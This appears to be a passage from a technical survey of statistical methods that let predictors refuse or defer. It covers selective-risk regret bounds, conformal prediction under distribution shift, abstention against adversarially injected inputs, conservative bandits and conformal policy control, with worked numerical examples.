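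With unlocking and δ = 0.05, the regret bound for the same numbers is about 2,070. The error rate can exceed ε by up to 7.5 percentage points if the wrapper releases everything, and by up to 14 points if it releases half. In one experiment, GPT-5.4 answered 28.2% of the questions wrongly, and the target was 20%. At full coverage, the theorem would have allowed an error rate of 27.5%, only slightly better than with no wrapper. The allowed excess over ε shrinks like 1/√T, so reducing it to a tenth takes 100 times as many cases.

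### Does the theorem guarantee any coverage?

Lee, Jung and Park show that always refusing is not the best choice in hindsight if some threshold releases answers and meets the target. If that threshold releases N* answers, its total loss is at least N*/(1 + λ) lower than the loss from always refusing. But ExAUL is only guaranteed a loss within R of the best threshold's. This guarantee rules out always refusing only if the loss from doing so exceeds the best threshold's by more than R.

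If λ = √T and the best threshold releases everything and errs at exactly the target rate, the gap between that threshold and refusing every case is T/(1 + √T), which is less than √T. The regret bound is more than 4√(T ln H), which is larger than this gap for any choice of two or more thresholds. A wrapper that refused every case would therefore satisfy the theorem, however long the run. At 30,000 cases, the gap is 172 and the bound allows 2,070. The paper doesn't make this comparison, but it follows from its formulas.

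A better predictor widens the gap. If the best threshold's error rate is below ε by a margin m, the gap is N*(1 + λm)/(1 + λ), or roughly mN* in a long run, which grows in proportion to T and eventually exceeds the regret bound. Each release can reduce the loss by at most the loss from one refusal, so subtracting R from the gap and dividing by that loss gives a minimum number of releases. The table shows this minimum for ε = 10%, H = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, when the best threshold releases everything.

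| Cases | Possible excess over ε at full coverage | Guaranteed coverage, best threshold errs on 10% | Guaranteed coverage, best threshold errs on 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 7.5 points | 0% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 points | 0% | 15% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.3 points | 0% | 39% |

In the last column, the coverage guarantee starts at about 48,000 cases and never exceeds 50%. For a predictor that only just meets the target, the theorem guarantees validity but no coverage. A fixed λ would eventually guarantee some coverage for such a predictor, but the error rate could then stay above ε by as much as 1/λ. With λ = 100 and ε = 0.1, the extra error could be up to one percentage point, and the guaranteed coverage would be at most 9%.

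### Tests on questions and dialogues

In practice ExAUL did much better than these bounds. The revised paper tested it with GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The confidence score measured how well an answer agreed with five other sampled answers. GPT-5.4-nano rated the answers with access to the reference answers. The next table gives selective risk on Natural Questions over 30,000 cases, and on single claims from longer answers.

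| Test | Target | No refusal | Bandit without unlocking | ExAUL | Learner that sees every outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, GPT-5.4 | 20% | 28.2% | 24.6% | 18.1% | 16.6% |
| Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 44.8% | 34.4% | 19.9% | 17.2% |
| Claims, GPT-5.4-nano | 30% | 47.8% | 35.6% | 25.4% | 21.1% |

The paper gives numerical coverage only for the claims, and plots it for the other tests. ExAUL released 31.8% of the claims. The bandit without unlocking released 58.5% but missed the target. The learner that received every outcome had more feedback than ExAUL but released only 26.3%, because it refused more often than it needed to.

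The experiments covered four environments:

- **Stationary:** questions came at random from one dataset, as in the first two rows of the table.
- **Shifting:** the stream moved between datasets, either suddenly, in alternating blocks or gradually. In one version with a 10% target and 60,000 questions, ExAUL's error rate ranged from 7.0% when a fifth of the questions came from the harder dataset, Natural Questions, to 13.8% when four fifths did.
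- **Adversarial:** GPT-5.4-mini saw the wrapper's past decisions and chose questions to make it fail. It began with hard questions, which made the wrapper refuse more, and then mixed in easy ones. ExAUL kept the error rate under the 20% target over 15,000 questions.
- **Interactive:** GPT-5.4-mini asked questions about a series of text passages, and GPT-5.4 answered them. The error rate fell to about 11% after 15,000 questions, against a target of 10% and about 19% without refusal.

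The adversary was much weaker than the one in the theorem, since it knew neither the algorithm nor the confidence scores. The ratings came from GPT-5.4-nano, which agreed with human annotators on 91.7% of about 4,300 answers, so its 8.3% disagreement rate was higher than the 5% target in some of the tests. GPT-5.4-nano also rated every released answer, whereas real users rate only some.

The quality of the confidence score can matter more than the algorithm. On Natural Questions, 44.5% of GPT-5.4's answers had the highest possible score, and 14.8% of those were wrong. Every threshold below 1 releases all of these top-scoring answers, so with a low risk target ExAUL moves towards refusing everything. Its measured selective risk then exceeded the target because it had released only a few answers, many of them during its early tests.

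### When only refusals reveal the outcome

Outcomes may instead be seen only for refused predictions. If software clears a chest X-ray and no radiologist reads it, nobody finds out at the time whether the software was right. A refused X-ray goes to a radiologist, who supplies an answer. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) studies this case. Its main example is a small device that can classify an input itself or send it to an accurate but costly model in the cloud. In this setting, the wrapper can test the predictor safely by refusing, so testing leads to extra refusals instead of extra errors.

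They assume a finite set of N classifiers, each of which can answer or refuse. The comparator is the classifier that refuses least often among those that make no errors over the whole run. Such a classifier always exists, because the set includes one that refuses everything. Their basic algorithm keeps a list of the classifiers it has never observed making an error. If they all agree on a case, it does what they do. Otherwise, it refuses with probability p and removes any classifier that the true label proves wrong. With probability 1 − p, it gives an answer that one of the remaining classifiers recommends.

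A classifier that makes errors will make about 1/p of them before a test detects one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm therefore makes at most 9N ln(2N/δ)/p errors, and its refusals exceed the comparator's by little more than pT. With ten classifiers, a million cases and δ = 0.05, setting p = 0.05 limits errors to about 10,800 and extra refusals to about 50,600. Lowering p to 0.01 raises the limit on errors to about 53,900 and reduces the limit on extra refusals to about 10,300.

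Varying p lets the wrapper keep errors to the order of T^μ and extra refusals to about the order of T^(1−μ), for any μ between 0 and 1. Gangrade and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve how this trade-off scales with T, even if the cases are independent random draws. A wrapper that makes only K extra refusals can't reliably detect a classifier that errs once in K cases. Following that classifier over T cases leads to about T/K errors, so the product of errors and extra refusals is at least of order T. The block argument for apple tasting gives the same kind of limit on errors and delay.

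Assuming an error-free comparator is demanding. If the labels are noisy, every classifier that answers often will eventually make an error, and the comparator may be the one that always refuses. A limit on how much more often the learner refuses than that comparator is then useless. None of the 600 classifiers that Gangrade and colleagues tested on small photographs and sensor readings was free of errors, so they removed a classifier only after its observed errors exceeded a small allowance. The results came close to the best trade-off available in hindsight, but their theorems don't cover this modification.

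## What if the data change or an adversary chooses the inputs?

A certified threshold can fail even if the base predictor and the wrapper stay the same. Suppose a hospital certifies a threshold for reading X-rays at ε = 0.05. In the calibration data, 90% of the released predictions are for adults, and 2% of those are wrong. The other 10% are for children, and 20% of those are wrong. The selective risk is 3.8%, so the threshold passes. The hospital then takes over a children's clinic, and children come to make up half of the released cases. The selective risk rises to 11%, and nobody will notice unless someone checks the released predictions.

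Only the mix of inputs changed here, which statisticians call *covariate shift*. This is easier to correct than a change in how inputs are labelled. If the hospital adopted new diagnostic criteria, for example, the same image could get a different label, and the old labels would no longer describe the new cases. The relabelled digits in SafePredict's MNIST test were an extreme case of such a labelling change.

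### Reweighting the old data

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) extends conformal prediction to covariate shift by weighting each calibration case. The weight is the density of the case's input in the new data divided by its density in the old data. Suppose the calibration set has 900 adults and 100 children, and half of the new patients are children. Each adult gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each child gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5, so one child counts as much as nine adults.

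Split conformal prediction takes its threshold from the sorted calibration scores. The weighted version uses the lowest score at which the cases at or below it have at least a fraction 1 − ε of the total weight. The total includes the new case, whose unknown score the method treats as infinite. If the new case alone has more than a fraction ε of the total weight, the threshold is infinite and the prediction set contains every label, which amounts to a refusal. The method therefore refuses inputs that are common in the new data but were very rare in the old.

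Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, with a target of 90% set coverage. They simulated a shift by resampling the test cases so that two of the five input variables had a different distribution. Over 5,000 random splits, the ordinary method's average coverage fell from 90.2% to 82.2%, and the correct weights brought it back to 90.8%. With the weights, coverage varied more from split to split than it had without a shift, because a few heavily weighted cases largely determine the threshold. A common formula for the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the 1,000 patients in the example, it gives an effective sample size of only 360.

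The guarantee requires that the distribution of labels given the inputs stays the same and that the user knows the density ratio. In the test above, Tibshirani and colleagues chose the ratio themselves. A real user would have to estimate it from unlabelled new cases, and errors in the estimate weaken the guarantee. No finite weight can make up for new inputs that could never have occurred in the old data.

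The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration samples. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) bounds the error for the one sample the user has. In the paper's example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the training data and 1% of the new population, so its members get a weight of about 21. Bounds based on the largest weight treat the calibration set as if it were 21 times smaller. At ε = 0.05, however, the subgroup accounts for only part of the errors that the target allows. The paper's main bound uses the average weight over the most heavily weighted 5% of new cases, which is 5.2, so it treats the calibration set as if it were only about five times smaller.

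For a wrapper that gives single answers, *Learn then Test* can use the same weights. Each calibration loss is multiplied by its weight, and the average of the results estimates the loss on the new data. Pournaderi describes a method by Almeida and colleagues that does this. Like the original *Learn then Test*, it can be applied to selective risk.

### Moving the threshold after each error

Often nobody knows how the data will change. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop all assumptions about the data, but the user must observe the outcome of every case. Their method replaces the fixed target ε with a working level ε_t, which it uses to build the next set. After each case, it updates the level:

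ε_(t+1) = ε_t + γ(ε − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working level by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger. A hit raises it by 0.0005, so one miss cancels nine hits. SafePredict updates its log-odds by the same rule.

The proof takes two steps. If the working level drops below 0, the set includes every label and cannot miss, so the level rises again. If it goes above 1, the set is empty and must miss, so the level falls. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates shows that γ times the difference between εT and the number of misses equals the total movement of the level, which cannot be large. If ε₁ is the starting level, the share of misses over T cases differs from ε by at most

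(max(ε₁, 1 − ε₁) + γ)/(γT)

With the values above and ε₁ = 0.1, this is 181/T, or 18 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 0.18 points after 100,000. Unlike SafePredict's bound, which limits the expected number of misses, it limits the actual number.

A larger step size γ gives a tighter bound and a faster response to change, but makes the sets' sizes fluctuate more. The best value depends on how fast the data change, which the user rarely knows. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) notes that Gibbs and Candès later solved this by running several step sizes in parallel and combining them.

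Their main example is predicting how much a stock's price will move each day, with a target of 90% coverage. The non-adaptive method recalculated its threshold every day from the last 1,250 trading days, but it still failed for long periods, including for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage over two-year windows stayed within the range expected from independent misses at a 10% rate. Gibbs and Candès examined 12 stocks and featured the four on which the non-adaptive method clearly failed, so the figures in the main text overstate how often it fails. They report that the adaptive method did well on all 12.

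The same argument works for any stretch of the run. Huang, Sharma and colleagues prove this in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) for a version that moves the score threshold directly, by η(err_t − ε). If scores lie between 0 and B, the misses in any window of W cases exceed εW by at most B/η + 1. With B = 1 and η = 0.05, the excess is at most 21, so at ε = 0.05 the method can't miss more than 22 times in a row. After a long good record, the adaptive method responds faster than SafePredict, because the limited range of its threshold keeps the record from building up indefinitely.

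### What the long-run bound means for refusals

As with split conformal prediction, if a wrapper answers only when the prediction set has one label, the bound applies to its joint error, not its selective risk. A small change to the update limits selective risk. The wrapper releases a prediction when its confidence, between 0 and 1, is above a threshold q. After a released error, q rises by η(1 − ε), and after a correct release it falls by ηε. Adding up these changes shows that the number of released errors exceeds ε times the number of releases by at most (1 − q₁)/η + 1, where q₁ is the starting threshold. With q₁ = 0.5 and η = 0.005, the excess is at most 101 errors on any sequence of data. But once q reaches 1, the wrapper refuses everything and q never changes. Lowering q during refusals would let the wrapper restart, but each reduction of size η would add one error to the bound.

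### A useless predictor with perfect coverage

The long-run bound doesn't guarantee that the sets are informative. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes a method that ignores the data. At ε = 0.1, it gives an all-inclusive set in the first 90% of cases and an empty set in the rest. Its miss rate differs from 10% by at most 1/T, much less than the 181/T above. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) uses as a baseline a version that repeats a short cycle, such as nine all-inclusive sets followed by an empty one. Similarly, a wrapper that refuses nine cases in ten and guesses blindly on the tenth has a joint error of at most 10% on any data, even if all its answers are wrong.

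One way to exclude such methods is to require low regret on the *quantile loss*. This loss is ε times the distance by which the threshold exceeds the true label's score, or 1 − ε times the distance by which it falls short. Suppose scores range from 0 to D and every true label scores D/2. A fixed threshold at D/2 has no loss, while the useless method loses ε(1 − ε)D per case on average, so its regret grows in proportion to T. The 2023 paper also gives a method whose regret on any interval of length k is at most of order √(k log T). In tests on images whose corruption level changed every 500 images, this method and a simpler one from the same paper had coverage closest to the target within short windows.

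*Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) argues that guarantees should also apply to the size of the prediction sets. Researchers usually prove coverage but measure size only in experiments, so a large set may reflect either an uncertain model or a poor conformal method. The paper notes that without assumptions, a guarantee for each case is impossible unless the set includes every label.

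### The cost of a tight long-run bound

The adaptive method has a drawback even when the data don't change. If every set has exactly a 10% chance of missing and the cases are independent, the number of misses in 10,000 cases has a standard deviation of 30. A method that must keep the total within, say, five of 1,000 therefore has to change its sets in response to chance. In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) study any method that keeps the miss rate over T cases within order T^(−β) of ε on every sequence. For independent data from one distribution, they add up how far each set's chance of missing is from ε. In the worst case, this total is at least of order T^β if β is above ½, and at least of order √T otherwise.

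Ordinary split conformal prediction also has a total of order √T, so requiring a bound with β up to ½ does not raise the order of the total. Adaptive conformal inference with a fixed step has β = 1, so its chance of missing keeps fluctuating by a fixed average amount however long it runs. Shrinking the steps over time lowers the total, but at β = ½ it is still of order T^(3/4). Gui and colleagues match the lower bound with a method that runs split conformal prediction and overrides it only when the miss count is about to leave the permitted range. For β = ½ and T = 10,000, ignoring constants, their method's total is about 100, compared with about 1,000 for the adaptive method with shrinking steps.

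They also consider separate limits for too many and too few misses, and the looser limit determines the penalty. A user who cares only about errors can therefore set a tight limit on too many misses and a loose one on too few without raising the order of the penalty. D-Prod's constant cap is one-sided in the same way.

*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (Liang, Ren and Chen, 2026) assumes more about the data to get a guarantee closer to the case at hand. The cases must be independent, but their distribution may jump at unknown times or drift slowly. The paper's algorithm, DriftOCP, tests for drift and updates its calibration set when it finds any. On the same total that Gui and colleagues measure, DriftOCP is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible for both kinds of change. The independence assumption excludes an opponent who reacts to earlier decisions.

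### Learners that refuse until they know

All these methods accept a steady rate of errors. A learner can aim for almost no mistakes if a known set of rules contains one that is always right. "Knows what it knows" learning, introduced in 2008, makes this assumption. The learner must answer only when it is certain and refuse otherwise, even if an adversary chooses every input. Unlike a wrapper, it has no base predictor and learns the rule itself.

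Suppose there are 100 candidate rules, one of which is always correct. The learner keeps the rules that agree with every label so far and answers only when they all agree. It never makes a mistake, and the label that arrives after each refusal eliminates at least one rule, so it refuses at most 99 times. An adversary can force all 99 refusals by picking cases on which only one wrong rule disagrees with the rest. A learner that instead always follows the majority never refuses, and it makes at most six mistakes because each one eliminates at least half of the remaining rules.

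Sayedi and colleagues (2010) relaxed the framework to allow some mistakes, which can prevent many refusals. If the learner in the example is allowed one mistake, it can follow the majority when the rules disagree and the minority has ten rules or fewer, and refuse when the minority is larger. Each of these refusals eliminates at least 11 rules, so there can be at most nine. If a majority answer is wrong, at most ten rules remain, and the learner can then refuse on every disagreement, at most nine more times. Allowing one mistake therefore cuts the maximum number of refusals from 99 to at most 18.

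Counting the rules gives no bound when there are infinitely many. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* that the error bounds in "knows what it knows" learning can be as large as the number of possible inputs, because the adversary controls the whole stream.

Goldwasser and colleagues (2020) and Kalai and Kanade (2021) studied a different setting, in which the learner has labelled training cases and receives all the test inputs at once, without labels. An adversary may have added arbitrary inputs to the test set. The learner can still make few mistakes on the whole test set while refusing few of the genuine cases. Refusing the adversary's inputs does not count against it. This setting might suit a lab that processes samples in weekly batches, but it does not suit a system that must answer each patient on arrival.

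### When refusing injected inputs is free

Goel and colleagues apply this idea to a stream of inputs. Clean inputs come independently from one distribution, but an adversary may replace the input with one of its own in as many rounds as it likes. In each round, the learner predicts 0 or 1 or refuses, then sees the correct label but not whether the adversary injected the input. Its error is the number of mistakes on all inputs plus the number of *wrongful refusals*, meaning refusals of clean inputs.

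The simplest example is a cut-off between 0 and 1, where every input above the cut-off has label 1 and every input below it has label 0. If a learner never refuses, an adversary can make it err in a constant fraction of rounds by always choosing inputs between the highest input known to have label 0 and the lowest known to have label 1. A learner that refuses in this gap makes no mistakes. After n − 1 clean inputs, a new clean one lands in the gap only if it is the closest of all n to the cut-off on its side. At most two of the n inputs can be, so the probability is at most 2/n. Over a million rounds, the expected number of wrongful refusals is therefore at most about 28. Injected inputs have correct labels, so they can only narrow the gap.

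A learner that refuses on every disagreement fails when the rules are slightly richer. Suppose label 1 applies inside either of two intervals, and the second is tiny and far from most of the data. Almost any input between two inputs known to have label 0 could lie in the undiscovered interval, so this learner refuses nearly everything. A better learner answers only when the nearest known inputs on both sides have the same label. With d intervals, it makes at most d mistakes, because each mistake reveals an interval or a break between two. Its wrongful refusals grow only like d log T.

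The general method requires a measure of how flexible a class of rules is. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if its rules can label the set in every possible way, and its *VC dimension* d is the size of the largest set that it shatters. Cut-offs have d = 1, because no cut-off can label the lower of two inputs 1 and the higher one 0. The algorithm tracks the probability that the remaining rules shatter k random clean inputs, starting with k = d:

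1. For each new input, it calculates what this probability would become if the label were 0, and if it were 1.
2. If both values are at least 60% of the current one, it refuses. Otherwise, it predicts the label with the higher value.
3. Once the label arrives, it discards the rules that disagree. When the probability has dropped to T^(−k), it lowers k by one.

When a prediction is wrong, the true label had the lower value, so each mistake cuts the probability by at least 40%. This can't happen many times before k drops. Clean inputs rarely cause a refusal, because the earlier levels have already made it very unlikely that k + 1 random inputs are shattered. Goel and colleagues state a bound of d² log T expected mistakes and 6d expected wrongful refusals. Their proof leaves out mistakes at the last level, and including them raises the mistake bound to d(d + 1) log T. For d = 10 and a million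 rounds, the corrected bounds are about 1,500 mistakes and 60 wrongful refusals. The algorithm doesn't need labels for the inputs it refuses.

However, it needs the exact distribution of clean inputs. An archive of past inputs is a poor substitute because some of the probabilities are of order T^(−d), which is far too small to estimate by simple counting.

### AbstainBoost

Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, remove this requirement. For every small subset of rounds, their algorithm, AbstainBoost, creates a "weak learner" that treats the inputs in that subset as clean and uses them to estimate the shattering probabilities. Most of the subsets contain injected inputs, but at least one is entirely clean, and its weak learner makes few mistakes. AbstainBoost ignores each weak learner's first predictions and takes a majority vote when enough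 of the others still answer. This shows that learning is possible, but there are far too many subsets for the algorithm to be practical.

Against an adversary that fixes its injected inputs in advance, AbstainBoost makes at most about T^(3a) mistakes and d²(log T)^(5/3) × T^(1−a) expected wrongful refusals over T rounds, up to constant factors, for any a between 0 and ⅓. With T = 1,000,000 and a = ¼, both powers of T are about 31,600. But (log T)^(5/3) is about 80, so even if d and the constants are 1, the refusal bound is about 2.5 million, more than the number of rounds. It drops below T only after about half a billion rounds. The result describes how errors grow in the long run and gives no useful guarantee for a million rounds.

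Some growth of this kind is unavoidable. Yu and Blanchard prove that there is a class with d = 1 on which an adversary can force every learner to make at least T^a/32 expected mistakes or T^(1−a)/2 expected wrongful refusals, for any a between 0 and 1. Over a million rounds, these bounds are about one mistake or 15,800 wrongful refusals at a = ¼, and 31 mistakes or 500 wrongful refusals at a = ½. A learner that knew the clean distribution could keep to about 28 mistakes and six wrongful refusals on the same class.

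The next table compares the upper bounds for a million rounds. The third row shows the bound for an earlier algorithm by Goel and colleagues for classes with d = 1. This bound matches the lower bound up to constants and a factor of log T.

| Learner | Rules | Knows the clean distribution | Mistakes | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses in the gap | Cut-offs | No | 0 | 28 |
| Shattering algorithm | d = 10 | Yes | 1,500 | 60 |
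| Algorithm for d = 1, a = ½ | d = 1 | No | 2,000 | 13,800 |
| AbstainBoost, a = ¼ | d = 1 | No | 31,600 (constant set to 1) | No useful bound |

For larger d, the upper bound on mistakes grows like T^(3a) and the lower bound like T^a, and nobody has closed this gap. Yu and Blanchard's guarantee against an adversary that reacts to the learner's decisions covers only classes with extra structure, such as linear classifiers. It is not known whether the guarantee extends to every class with a finite VC dimension. A variant that receives labels only for the inputs it answers has nearly the same bounds.

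### Why the labels must be correct

In all of this work on injected inputs, the adversary chooses the inputs but not their labels. Every label, including those of injected inputs, must come from a single rule in a class the learner knows in advance. A single wrong label can break the method. Suppose the true cut-off is 0.5, and someone records label 1 for an input at 0.2. The learner discards every cut-off above 0.2 and answers 1 for an input at 0.4 instead of abstaining. When the correct label, 0, arrives, no cut-off fits all the data, so the learner has no rule left to use.

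Medical labels contain errors, and radiologists disagree about some scans, so no fixed rule matches every recorded label. Goel and colleagues mention noisy labels as a natural extension, but their theorems don't cover that case. SafePredict and adaptive conformal inference don't require a rule that matches every label, because they compare errors with a target rate above zero instead of identifying the true rule.

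## What if the safe default is another policy or model?

A refusal is a safe default only if someone else can take over in time. If a language model that steers a car refuses to give a command, the car keeps moving and may hit something. The default then has to be an action. An action can fail, and its loss depends on the situation in which the default takes over, whereas a refusal has the same loss in every case.

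In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues trained such a default for a simulated car that moves at constant speed among obstacles. Their wrapper, ReGuard, estimates whether the car could still avoid a collision after the proposed action. If not, it substitutes its own action. When ReGuard chose every action, the car reached its goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A guard that could only stop the car had the lowest failure rate because each stop ended the simulation. However, the car reached its goal no more often with that guard than with none.

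ReGuard was weak at predicting whether its own fallback would still work, identifying only 56% of the proposed actions from which the fallback then failed to recover. Training ReGuard also requires a simulator that reports accidents reliably, and the method has no proven limit on its failure rate. Other methods have proven limits, but most are relative to the default's performance.

### Exploring on a budget

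Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, consider a company that earns a steady income from its website and wants to try new designs. Standard bandit algorithms try every option early on, including the bad ones, but the company can't afford to fall more than 10% behind its usual income at any time. The learner must therefore satisfy this condition after every round:

learner's total reward ≥ (1 − α) × default's total reward

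Here α is the tolerated loss as a share of the default's reward, and the *budget* is the amount by which the left side exceeds the right. Suppose α = 0.1 and the default is the current design, which earns 0.5 per round. Each round with the current design adds 0.05 to the budget, and each round with a new design that earns nothing subtracts 0.45. Since a new design might earn nothing, the learner must use the current design for nine rounds to build up a budget of 0.45 before its first experiment.

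The simplest approach, BudgetFirst, uses the default until the budget covers the worst possible exploration losses of the whole run. Wu and colleagues propose a better one, Conservative UCB, which alternates between saving and exploring. ("UCB" stands for "upper confidence bound".) Each round has three steps:

1. The learner computes a confidence interval for the average reward of each new design and proposes the option with the highest upper end.
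2. It works out what the budget would be after this round if every new design's average were at the lower end of its interval.
3. If that budget is zero or more, it uses the proposed option. Otherwise, it uses the default.

The intervals are wide at first. Suppose there are four new designs, rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and there is a 5% chance that some interval is wrong. If a design earns 0.6 on average, the lower end of its interval stays at zero until the learner has tried it about 100 times. Those trials alone require about 900 default rounds.

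With probability at least 1 − δ, Conservative UCB satisfies the condition in every round. The condition applies to average rewards, so the company's actual income can still fall below the limit by chance. The algorithm adds regret of order KL/(αμ), where K is the number of new designs, μ is the default's average reward and L is a logarithmic factor. BudgetFirst instead multiplies the whole regret by a factor of order 1/(αμ), and 1/(αμ) is 20 in the example. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid extra regret of order K/(αμ) in the worst case.

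The constants in the theorem's regret bound are large. In the paper's simulations, the default earned 0.5 per round, the best alternative 0.6 and three others 0.4, so always choosing the default lost 0.1 per round relative to the best option. At α = 0.1, using the simpler of the paper's two interval formulas, the bound falls below the regret of always choosing the default only after about 380,000 rounds. In the simulations, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as the unrestricted algorithm.

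A similar strategy works when an adversary chooses the new designs' rewards and the default's reward is fixed. The safety condition then holds for the actual rewards, but the extra regret is of order 1/(αμ)². With four designs and a million rounds, the regret bound is over 100 million, so only the safety condition is informative.

The loss that this condition allows grows with time, whereas D-Prod's cap is constant. As with SafePredict, a long good record can allow a long failure. After 1,000 default rounds, the budget is 50, which is enough for 111 consecutive rounds with no reward.

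*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the idea to settings where the reward of each action also depends on features of the current case, such as the visitor's interests. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) points out limitations of the earlier algorithms and proposes improvements. The problem is harder when actions have lasting effects. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that returning to the default may then not rebuild the budget immediately. For example, a delivery robot that has explored a dead end must drive back before its usual route earns anything.

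### Testing a new policy on old data

A *policy* is a rule, often partly random, for choosing an action in each situation. *Safe policy improvement* starts from a policy with an acceptable record and looks for a better one that keeps the risk acceptable. Many methods limit how far the new policy can differ from the old one. Prinster and colleagues point out that users of these methods want to limit harm but have to set a limit on change instead, so they must find out by trial and error how much change is safe.

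Seldonian algorithms, which Thomas and colleagues presented in 2019, let the user set the limit on harm directly. The algorithm chooses a candidate policy using one part of the data and tests it on another part. If the test doesn't show that the candidate meets the limit, the algorithm returns "no solution found" and the old policy stays in place. The refusal here applies to a whole policy rather than to a single prediction.

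Data from the safe policy can help test a new one if the safe policy sometimes took the actions the new one would take. Suppose the safe policy chose action A in 900 of 1,000 cases and action B in 100. A failed 9 times (1%) and B failed 10 times (10%), so the safe policy's risk is 1.9%. A new policy would choose A in 10% of cases and B in 90%, perhaps because B works much better when it doesn't fail. To estimate the new policy's risk, the user weights each case by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the new policy's probability of choosing that action divided by the safe policy's. Cases with B get a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9, and cases with A get 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. The weighted failure rate is 9.1%.

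If the user does this for many candidates and picks the boldest one that looks safe, they will tend to pick one whose risk happens to look lower in the data than it really is. The same problem arises when a user picks the best of many thresholds.

### Capping the likelihood ratio

*Conformal Policy Control*, by Prinster and colleagues, builds the choice of candidate into the calibration. The candidates all lie on a path between the safe policy and the new one, and a cap β on the likelihood ratio sets the position on the path. The probability of each action is proportional to the smaller of two numbers:

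- the new policy's probability of the action
- β times the safe policy's probability of the action

The capped policy equals the safe policy at the lowest useful β and the new policy at a high enough β. In the example, the new policy gives A and B probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. With β = 1, the smaller numbers are both 0.1, so the capped policy chooses each action half the time.

The wrapper then calibrates β on the safe policy's data. For each β, it computes the weighted failure rate after adding one imaginary case with the highest possible weight and a loss of 1. It searches upward from the lowest β, the safest setting, and stops just before this rate first exceeds ε, as in generalized conformal risk control. The table shows this for the example.

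| Cap β | Share of cases with B | Risk without correction | Corrected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 (safe policy) | 10% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| 0.67 | 40% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 50% | 5.5% | 6.0% |
| 9 (new policy) | 90% | 9.1% | 9.9% |

At ε = 0.05, the wrapper sets β ≈ 0.67 and takes B in 40% of cases, four times as often as the safe policy.

The likelihood ratios are the same kind of weights used for covariate shift, but the wrapper doesn't have to estimate them. It causes the change, so it can compute the ratios exactly from the two policies' probabilities.

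When an action is a long sequence, such as a text or a protein, there are too many possible actions to list them all and compute their shares. The wrapper therefore uses *rejection sampling*. It draws a proposal from the safe policy and accepts it with probability equal to the likelihood ratio divided by β, capped at 1. At β = 0.67, it accepts every B but only 17% of the As. It needs about four proposals on average to accept one, and 40% of the accepted actions are Bs. When β is large, drawing proposals from the new policy takes fewer attempts. The user never sees the rejected proposals, so a rejection, unlike a refusal, only adds computing time.

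For losses between 0 and 1, Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most

ε + max(ε, 1 − ε) × r

where r measures how much the chosen cap changes, in relative terms, when one calibration case replaces another. With ε = 0.05 and r = 0.01, the excess is at most about one percentage point. Unlike generalized conformal risk control, this method doesn't need a smooth loss. Only the policy has to vary smoothly with β, and capping the ratio ensures that it does.

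The theorem assumes exact weights. After several rounds of improvement, the data come from several earlier policies, and computing the weights exactly would require summing over every possible order of the cases. Prinster and colleagues instead treat the earlier policies as a single mixture and estimate the highest weight from samples. The theorem doesn't cover these approximations, so experiments are needed to check whether the method meets its target in practice.

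### Active learning and sequence design

The first test used *active learning*, in which a learner chooses which data points to add to its training set. Prinster and colleagues used three datasets, on robot arms, aircraft wings and healthcare use. They used an artificial rule to mark some records infeasible, and it tended to exclude the unusual records that the learner would otherwise be more likely to choose. With ε = 0.2, the wrapper kept the share of infeasible choices at the target while the learner's prediction error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without a cap.

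The second test imitated the design of biological molecules. The task was to improve sequences of 32 symbols drawn from an alphabet of 32, and the score depended on four hidden patterns of four symbols each. The safe policy was a small language model with 14 million parameters, trained on improvements that a genetic algorithm had found starting from a single feasible sequence. In each later round, the model produced new sequences and learned from their scores.

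Without a cap, the share of infeasible sequences rose to over 80%. The wrapper controlled this share, and with targets above 60%, the search did slightly better than without a cap, probably because it wasted fewer evaluations. These targets would be far too high if infeasible sequences did any harm, so the test is better evidence that a cap can reduce wasted effort than that it can prevent accidents. The test also used an artificial scoring function, so nobody made or tested a real molecule.

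### What the old data can't show

The weights correct for the change in policy but not for changes in the environment. In the example, if B's failure rate doubles to 20% after calibration, the capped policy's risk rises from 4.6% to 8.6%, even with the same policy and cap. Prinster and colleagues assume a stationary environment and suggest monitoring for shifts and recalibrating when they occur.

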